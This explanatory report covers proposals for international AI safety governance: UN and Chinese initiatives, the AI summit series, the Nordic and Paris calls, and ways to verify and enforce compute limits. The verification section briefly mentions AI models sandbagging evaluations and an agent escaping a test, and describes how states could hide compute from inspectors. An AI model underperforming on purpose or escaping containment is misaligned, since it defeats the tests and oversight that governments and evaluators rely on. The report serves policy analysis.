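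Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the framework before the summit that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Guterres did not want one model for every country either. In his opening speech, reported by WAM (2026), he asked for comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. Agreement on these would help governments rely on each other's test results, but no government would have to account for its conduct to a conference of the others.

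Much of the rest concerned money and access. The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that countries in a region share a pool of AI chips. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build AI capacity, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the declaration names no donors, according to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung.

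It is not yet clear who backs the call. The UN had planned no negotiated outcome, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the US or Chinese government. The UN expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend, which suggests that both governments wanted to follow the discussion, but attending would not commit them to anything.

Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. He said he would advise his successor to make it a priority, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, but the UN had not yet chosen one when the summit met. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so the United States or China could veto a candidate who seemed too eager to regulate AI.

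### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier in Shanghai, and China suggested that city as the headquarters. Chinese officials presented it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation, share AI's benefits with poorer countries and coordinate their rules and technical standards, none of which requires inspectors or the power to stop a training run.

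The organisation has a founding agreement and a defined group of signatories, which the UN Dialogue and the AI summits lack. Its members could therefore start to work like a COP fairly soon. They could meet regularly, agree on testing standards and later negotiate binding duties among themselves.

The main weakness of the China-led AI organisation is that more than 160 UN members, including the United States, did not sign. It cannot hold American developers to account, and the US government would probably see its standards as an attempt to help Chinese companies. But its membership could grow. When China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, Britain, France and Germany joined despite American objections, partly because they wanted influence and business. Poorer countries would have a similar reason to join the AI organisation if it gave them computing power or access to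 capable models.

China has also continued to support a leading role for the UN. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference proposes a "United Nations-centered" system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. China's organisation could complement the UN if it dealt mainly with development and left safety to others. But if it and the UN each wrote their own testing standards, governments could choose the weaker set.

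### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Some people see the series as an emerging COP, because the meetings are regular, the host changes, and companies and campaigners attend alongside ministers. The series also has its own scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

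But the summits have no formal parties and impose no duties. Each host chooses the guests and the subject, and no permanent secretariat checks whether governments keep their promises. A state can ignore one declaration and still sign the next. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and several missed the deadline without penalty.

Critics also complain that the series has drifted away from safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) affirms that AI should be safe at every stage from design to use. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) still supports safety institutes but gives innovation and inclusivity a place beside safety. The summits after Bletchley also dropped "safety" from their names, with an "AI Seoul Summit", an "AI Action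 Summit" in Paris and an "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

*4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) reports that 61 countries signed a statement in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation", while the British government cited concerns about national security and global governance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. In New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration without concrete commitments. Critics said it was too generic to protect the public, according to The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*.

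A wider agenda made sense because governments whose countries build no frontier models have little to offer a technical discussion about controlling them, but many want investment and computing power. About three times as many countries signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley. The summits also led to some practical work. Several governments founded safety institutes after Bletchley and linked them in a network. The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) reaffirmed the commitment to start the UN's panel and Dialogue.

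A series of meetings can become an institution even without a treaty. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement on security and human rights in Cold War Europe. They then met every few years to review how well they were keeping it. Their conference later acquired a permanent secretariat, and in 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The AI summits could begin the same way, by opening each meeting with a review of what governments and companies had done since the last one. They would have to move much faster than the European conference, which took 20 years to become an organisation.

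### Norway, Finland and the Paris Call

Some governments have started without the United States and China. In September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

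This last idea is close to a COP, except that governments would meet when a system became capable of something dangerous instead of on a regular schedule. They would have difficulty finding out in time. The statement does not specify the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and the developer will usually know first that its system has crossed one. Governments would have to require companies to report their test results, including those for unreleased systems.

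Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA has inspectors and a yearly conference of its members. It took more than three years to create, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to its opening in 1957, even though both superpowers came to support it.

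Leaders or ministers from 20 countries initially signed the Nordic call, along with the president of the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states had signed, according to Global Issues. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign initially.

France then organised its own declaration. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Security. Participants included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei were among the executives.

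The signatories accepted different responsibilities:

- Developers promised to publish what they know about their systems' capabilities, limits and risks, help independent experts evaluate them, and provide ways to shut them down.
- Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers.
- Governments, developers and researchers promised to create a common framework for evaluations, covering misuse and loss of control. The signatories will put results that are not sensitive in a public repository and improve early warnings about serious incidents.

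These promises are much more specific than the New Delhi declaration, and companies made some of them directly. But the French communiqué set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). At Bridgetown, Macron said that the signatories included 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, and that access to markets should depend on accepting the call's principles.

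The two groups could easily work together, since Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Nordic call and took part in the Paris meeting. Most of the countries involved are middle powers, which have some international influence but are not superpowers. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a discussion of how such countries and developing nations could shape global safety standards.

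The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the best precedent for a coalition of this kind. Governments had tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but its consensus rule allowed only weak limits. In October 1996, Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 did. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost stopped.

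The ban proved fragile, however, when members felt threatened by a country outside it. Finland withdrew in January 2026 because of the danger from Russia. A coalition on AI would have this problem from the start. A treaty without the United States and China would leave out most of the companies it needed to regulate. Its members could still do useful preparation by agreeing on tests, training evaluators and writing a text that the two leading powers could join later.

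Britain may try to bring those powers in through the G20, whose members include both. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI to be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Altman told the G7 in June 2026 that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to Newsday (2026). The G20 has no treaty duties to enforce, but its leaders could tell their officials to start negotiating them.

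### Washington and Beijing alone

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. The difference in name could matter, because talks about superintelligence would focus on the most powerful systems, while talks about AI in general could easily turn to chips and trade.

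A working channel could help well before any treaty. If an AI agent from China broke into an American hospital, Washington could ask Beijing whether the break-in was an accident before treating it as an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The following month they concluded the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Both steps followed from the same fear of an accidental war, though the hotline did not produce the treaty.

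In September 2025, the Trump administration rejected calls for a legally binding global body to oversee AI and preferred voluntary frameworks and domestic safeguards, according to Fast Company (2025). A year later, Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct. But his administration also signed the New Delhi declaration and sent its Treasury secretary to the Paris meeting. It seems to object to binding rules and international institutions more than to discussions. A bilateral agreement would suit it best, because the United States would negotiate every term and its main rival would accept the same limits.

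A bilateral deal's main weakness is that the two governments could write it to suit themselves. They might protect their companies from claims by foreign victims, or restrict other countries' access to AI in the name of safety. According to Berliner Zeitung, Renata Dwan and Gill have also pointed out that neither country supported earlier central safety initiatives. Both signed general statements at Bletchley and New Delhi, but it isn't clear that either would accept a duty.

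### Who is in the room?

Mottley complained at Bridgetown that small states often get no say in the rules that affect them. According to allAfrica, she agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. The United States and China would have little reason to raise either demand in bilateral talks, because both would burden their own companies. Including smaller states would therefore change what the negotiations covered.

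Smaller states are also less able to protect themselves. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited in Global Issues. A brief that the UN panel published the day before the Bridgetown summit recommends testing AI systems in local languages, because the systems perform worse in many of them and can be less safe. Evaluators who work only in English or Chinese may miss a failure in a Caribbean creole, so wider participation would improve the tests and make them fairer.

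Civil society groups have complained since the first summit, at Bletchley. Before it began, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter saying that large companies dominated the event and that it marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Campaigners made a similar complaint about the Council of Europe's closed drafting group. Civil society representatives did attend the Paris meeting in November 2026, but the companies invited there were also signatories.

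Negotiators need the companies because they know the most about their own systems, but the companies have an interest in weak rules. Most COPs let companies and campaigners attend as observers, who can usually speak but cannot vote. The tobacco convention is stricter and requires its parties to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. An AI COP could not limit developers' involvement as strictly, because it would depend on them for evidence, but it could leave the decisions to governments and publish what each company had asked for.

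The speed of a negotiation depends at least as much on the decision rule, and on how much the treaty demands, as on the number of countries taking part. Large negotiations are not always slow, which weakens the case for a small group, namely that AI is developing too quickly for nearly 200 governments to negotiate over it. The landmine treaty took only 14 months because the coalition behind it did not let opponents block the text. The climate convention took about 17 months because negotiators left out binding targets. By contrast, the talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty in more than a decade.

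Governments could also let a few countries write the first draft while all countries keep the right to change it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began this way. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then obtained stronger promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

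The most promising route for AI is for the United States and China to draft a short text on incident warnings and independent tests, which the UN could let other governments amend before anyone signed. If the two powers produced nothing, the countries behind the Nordic and Paris calls could write the first draft, though Washington and Beijing would then be harder to bring in. Smaller states could ask for computing power, help with testing and compensation for harm in return for joining. They would need those promises in precise terms, with dates. More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament.

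## How would anyone know whether a state was complying?

Governments could already check some commitments on AI, such as how many chips a declared data centre holds. They could not yet reliably check what those chips were computing, and would struggle to find a small data centre that a state had hidden. A COP needs such facts to compare what its parties have done with what they promised. Under an AI version of R2P, other states would need evidence that a host government knew about a dangerous system and could have halted work on it, but let the work continue.

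### Reports from governments

The Paris Agreement relies on self-reporting. Every two years, each party submits a report on its emissions and its progress towards its own target. Many parties missed the first deadline, at the end of 2024. A team of experts checks each report for gaps and errors, and other governments can then question the party about it. The experts are not allowed to judge whether the target is ambitious enough.

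Reviewers can find contradictions within a report, or between the report and public data, but they miss whatever a government fails to measure or deliberately leaves out. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that the energy industry's methane emissions were about 70% higher than governments had reported. Satellites can measure methane, but an AI training run emits nothing comparable, so reviewers of an AI report would have less to check it against.

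Self-reporting exposes few secrets because each government chooses what to disclose. Miotti (2023) proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* that states report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips. Others would have to verify these reports and look for secret sites, but the draft left the rules for outside investigators to be negotiated later.

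Incident reports cover single events, such as an AI agent escaping from a test. The nearest precedent is a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which the Soviet government admitted only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

Such reports reveal failures that someone has noticed. They miss dangerous systems that have not yet done any harm, and intrusions that the developer overlooks or hides. AI accidents leave no radioactive fallout for other states to detect, but the victims may have records, so a COP could ask the host state and the victim for separate reports and compare them. The reports would show outsiders how to break into the same computers, so governments would have to keep the details confidential until someone had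 fixed the weakness.

### Testing the models

Independent evaluators can find dangers that nobody has reported. They might ask a model to attack a simulated computer network, for example, and measure how far it gets. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which wants outsiders to be able to confirm what a system can do, how its developer trained it and whether the safety tests were done properly.

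Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why it is difficult for rival states to test each other's AI models. The evaluators must be sure they are testing the model the developer actually uses, both sides must keep their secrets, and the tests must measure what matters. Some AI chips can already run a test in a protected area that accepts only code both sides have approved, so the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluators cannot copy the model. But these chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

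Testing can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a low score does not rule it out, because the evaluators may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Testing one model also reveals nothing about others that the developer has not declared. A security failure could expose both the model, which is the developer's most valuable secret, and the evaluators' questions, some of which may concern weapons.

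### Counting chips and finding data centres

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that an agency could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

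Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. They expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

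A hidden data centre's size mainly determines whether a satellite can spot it. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one trial, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

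These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. Their estimate of the smallest detectable site comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

Human sources can reveal violations that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These methods need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

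A full chip register would show rivals how much computing power a country's companies and armed forces had. It would also give them a list of targets in a war, so some governments would resist declaring military sites.

### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared building and install cameras to check that none are removed. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an inspection team should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as possible with current technology, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also can't tell what a rack of servers is computing by looking at it.

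The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most relevant record of inspecting private industry. By September 2019, its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had carried out 4,007 industrial inspections in more than 80 countries and were doing 241 a year, according to the United Nations. The OPCW planned only 200 for 2025 and had completed 154 of them, in 37 countries, by early October, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Britain wants to return to 241 a year, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

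Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared. If a party suspects a violation at any other site, the convention lets it demand a challenge inspection at short notice in any other party's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

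No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, although the OPCW still trains staff for them, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). A government that asks for one might have to reveal its intelligence sources and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return.

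Sudan is a current example of this reluctance. The United States says that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in 2024, which the Sudanese authorities deny. In July 2026, the United States demanded immediate inspections and rejected Sudan's own inquiry as a substitute (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026). By late November, some members had asked Sudan for clarification, but the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said that her staff had still received no detailed information (The National, *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks*, 2026). The staff cannot start an investigation unless a member asks for one.

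The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would make challenge inspections harder to obtain than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a majority of its council would have to approve each one. A better rule would let inspections go ahead unless a large majority objected. It would also require a few random visits every year, so that a visit did not amount to an accusation.

Inspectors can notice that a government's account is wrong long before they can find what is missing. In Syria, they found signs of cheating but could not uncover all of it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile. Other countries took most of it abroad and destroyed it under the OPCW's supervision. For more than 11 years, the secretariat reported that the declaration was neither accurate nor complete, according to the OPCW (2026). The government fell in December 2024, and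 in June 2026 its successors added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

### Is AI more like chemical or biological weapons?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its first members and then secretly built a vast biological weapons programme. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

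Members began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the talks failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. Members still exchange yearly reports about their laboratories, though many do not send one. About four people staff the convention's support unit, while the OPCW employs about 500.

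Compliance is easier to verify for chemical weapons than for biological weapons, partly for technical reasons. A militarily useful chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and a plant that inspectors can visit. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen from a single vial, often with the same equipment used to make vaccines.

Governments have a better chance of verifying limits on training leading AI models than limits on who has a model or what they do with it. Training is more like making chemical weapons, because it takes a large industrial site, a lot of electricity and traceable supplies. A finished model is more like a pathogen, because someone can copy it onto a disk, run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, and use it for either medicine or an attack. Limits on training will become harder to verify if dangerous systems need fewer chips.

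### What is ready and what needs years of work

In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected only limited verification even then, because armies would not let rivals examine the software. Their estimates can be combined with those of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart:

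| Method | When it could work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | At once | Governments must let them in |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | After a little preparation | Accomplices may keep quiet or lie |
| Devices added to existing chips or networks | Several months to two years for early versions | A determined state may get around them |
| New security features built into chips | Several years | New chips must replace old ones, and rivals may not trust the manufacturer |
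| Combined checks on what data centres compute | About five years | Governments must pay for the research and equipment |

Early versions of the added devices may not be good enough. Harack and colleagues think governments might build and install some of these devices in as little as several months. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the devices and built-in features until researchers have made much more progress. All these estimates depend on governments starting serious work.

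The most ambitious of these methods would let a state prove what its chips had done without revealing its secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a process with four steps:

1. As the host's data centre works, its equipment produces a short code for each piece of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but changing the data later would produce a mismatch.
2. The host sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
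3. Computers there check that the data match the codes, and then test whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The neutral data centre would be the hardest part, because two rivals would have to trust every machine in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a declared cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The method does not help find undeclared chips.

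A simpler option is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The chips could still run a model that answers users' questions, but they would be inefficient for a large training run. The restriction would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

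### Why compute is easier to limit than capability

Before a training run ends, inspectors can estimate the most training a data centre could have done by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time available. They cannot fully measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and the developer can increase those capabilities later by giving the model new tools or more training.

The estimate still leaves room for cheating. Suppose inspectors confirm how a data centre with 10,000 H100s spent 95% of its time. If the chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed, the unexplained 5% is enough to reach 10^24 operations in about two months. That is the ceiling in *If Anyone Builds It*. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare have ceilings of up to 10^27. The next table shows how long a completely hidden cluster would take to reach different ceilings at the same speed.

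| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A stricter limit is much harder to verify. Breaking the highest limit within a year would take a cluster of nearly 100,000 chips, which would be hard to hide, but breaking the lowest would take only about 100 chips in a container.

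Better algorithms will force governments towards stricter limits. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall tenfold in a little over two years. Even if chips got no faster, a system that takes 100,000 hidden chips today would then take 10,000, and about 1,000 after four and a half years. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because better software will not greatly reduce the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which the IAEA has for decades put at eight kilograms.

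Hidden computing capacity is becoming harder to find because developers are learning to train one model across several data centres. A state could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each too small for satellites to find reliably. Harack and colleagues assume that dispersed training will soon be almost as efficient as training at one site, so they want rules to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. This is sensible because the supply of new chips will stay easy to monitor for longer than data centres will.

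Even if a compute limit is well verified, a model trained below it could still be dangerous, so governments would need to evaluate models as well as count chips. Baker and colleagues point out that governments must separately work out whether a technical rule addresses the danger that worries them.

### Who would declare that a state had failed?

Someone would still have to decide whether the evidence showed a breach. The UN's scientific panel could say whether a type of system was dangerous, but it has no access to secret projects. The climate panel, its closest equivalent, assesses research and does not rule on whether a country has kept its promises.

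National AI safety institutes have more practical experience, because several have tested leading models. But each depends on its own government, and China is not a member of their international network. If the American and British institutes declared a Chinese system unsafe, Beijing would probably reject the finding, as Washington would a Chinese finding against an OpenAI system.

A treaty secretariat could combine inspection reports, test results and chip records, and publish its conclusions quickly. It would need protection from the large states that paid most of its budget. Governments usually let a secretariat establish the facts but keep the final decision for themselves. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA's inspectors reported on Iran's nuclear activities, and the agency's 35-member Board of Governors then voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations.

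The Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. An accused state can sit on the council, as Sudan did until November 2026, when the members approved a group of African representatives that did not include Sudan.

Member states may also demand less than their own technical criteria require. In 2021 they decided that Syria would regain its suspended rights only after the director-general confirmed that it had taken all the required steps. Libnanews' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the council adopted a decision on reinstating those rights, sponsored by 66 countries. SNHR reports that 19 of the secretariat's 26 issues were still unresolved ten days earlier. Members had a good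 reason to be flexible, since Syria's new government was cooperating, but they could be just as flexible with a powerful ally that was not.

An AI treaty could reduce this risk by having the secretariat, with help from outside evaluators, publish its finding first. The finding would stand unless a large majority of the parties rejected it within a few weeks, and the accused state would have no vote. Under the World Trade Organization's even stronger version of this rule, members adopt a panel's ruling on a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it or a party appeals. The United States and China may refuse to join on these terms, but they might accept them for narrow questions of fact, such as whether a state had declared a data centre.

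Under R2P, the Security Council would still decide whether a state was manifestly failing, and a host state with a veto could block that decision. A secretariat could send the host government a dated notice of any dangerous test result, so that the government could no longer claim it did not know. Monitors at the data centre could then show whether the work had stopped.

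## What could be done about a state that refuses?

Other governments could penalize most states that refuse an AI treaty or neglect a duty to protect people from AI, but they could not use the Security Council to force the United States or China to comply. Their options also depend on whether a state never joins a treaty, joins and breaks it, or leaves.

### Staying out, breaking the rules and leaving

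Iran, Libya and Yemen have never become parties to the Paris Agreement, according to The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement*. They have no obligations under it and face no penalty for staying out, though Iran is one of the world's ten largest emitters.

A state that stayed outside an AI treaty would still owe other countries due diligence under customary law. If it breached that duty and injured another state, the injured state could take countermeasures, which means suspending one of its own obligations to that state, for example under a trade agreement, until the breach ended. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force. Lawyers disagree about whether uninjured states may take them too.

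Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and later broke it. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, more than three years after Syria joined.

The United States is a milder example. *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency withheld the country's emissions data from the United Nations for the first time. The United States was still a party to the climate convention, which requires developed countries to report their emissions every year. The convention has no penalty for failing to report, because governments never adopted the compliance procedure its drafters had planned.

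Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was about to miss its target. It had promised to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6% below the 1990 level, but they were well above that level when it gave notice in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said that buying enough foreign emission credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the target period ended, so the protocol's compliance committee never ruled on the missed target. The committee could have deducted the shortfall, plus 30%, from Canada's allowance for the next period, but Canada had already refused to accept a target for that period. Canada has not rejoined the protocol, whose last targets expired in 2020, but it remains in the climate convention and has belonged to the Paris Agreement since 2016.

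The United States never ratified Kyoto, and it has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first exit took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden reversed it within months. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the UN received notice, according to Anews' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026). That month, the Trump administration also announced that it would leave 66 agreements and organisations, including the climate convention, according to Outlook India's *Trump Withdraws US From More Than 60 Global Institutions*.

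The US exit from the convention is due to take effect on 27 February 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). It would make a return to the Paris Agreement harder. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

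One large country's departure can undo some of what the others achieve. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme projected about 0.1°C more warming than it had a year earlier, assuming that governments keep their promises. It attributed the change to the US withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026).

Like the Paris Agreement, an AI treaty could require a year's notice before a state withdraws, which would give the remaining members time to prepare. But at the growth rate that Pilz and his co-authors measured, leading AI supercomputers would become about two and a half times as powerful during that year. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would make a departing state give up its large chip clusters. That might deter a small state from leaving, but a major power that had decided to leave could keep its clusters anyway.

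### Nine votes and no veto

Under R2P, sanctions and force need the Security Council's approval. The Council has 15 members, and a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour and none against from the five permanent members. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, which allowed the Council to authorise the Libyan operation.

Suppose the Council votes on sanctions against the United States for permitting a dangerous training run. If the United States votes against the resolution, it fails, even if the other 14 members vote in favour. The same would happen with a resolution against China. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement, such as a recommendation to negotiate, so the accused state can still vote on sanctions and force. The Council has mostly ignored even this limited duty for decades.

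Britain and France, where Google DeepMind and Mistral are based, have the same protection. In Pilz and his co-authors' data, the United States and China together had about 90% of the performance of large AI computing systems. The Council could therefore impose sanctions on the hosts of at most a tenth of that computing power, and the share is smaller still because Britain, France and Russia have some of it.

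Permanent members can also use their vetoes to protect allies. If the Council wanted to penalise the United Arab Emirates over a data centre that served an American company, the United States could veto the resolution. Japan, South Korea and Israel could probably expect similar help. The Council could therefore use the coercive part of pillar three only against a state that has no veto and no ally willing to use one.

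A resolution against such a state could still fail. Even if all five permanent members supported it, it would need votes from four of the ten elected members, so seven of them could block it by withholding theirs. The Council did agree on sanctions against North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. China and Russia voted for repeated rounds until 2017. The sanctions made the weapons programme more expensive but did not stop it, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

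Unequal enforcement can still be worthwhile. When the Council stops a massacre in a weak country, it saves people there even if it ignores a massacre in a stronger one. This argument is weaker for AI, because the exempt states host nearly all of the most dangerous projects, and a system that escaped control in one of them could harm people in every country that obeyed the rules.

### Can states get around the veto?

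When a veto blocks the Council, nine of its members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure, created in 1950. No permanent member can veto the call. In February 2022, the Council called a session on Russia's invasion of Ukraine despite Russia's vote against it. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia kept fighting, but the vote made it harder to dismiss the opposition to the war as purely Western.

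In an AI case, the Assembly could recommend that governments stop selling chips to a host state or stop buying its AI services. A majority of small states could pass such a recommendation, but hardly any of them make chips or buy enough AI to matter to a large developer. The recommendation would have an effect only if the few states with economic power over the host agreed with it.

Since April 2022, the Assembly has also had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. A host state that vetoed action against itself would face public questions about the evidence. If a treaty secretariat had already published a test result, the host would struggle to claim that the danger was imaginary, but it could still let the work continue.

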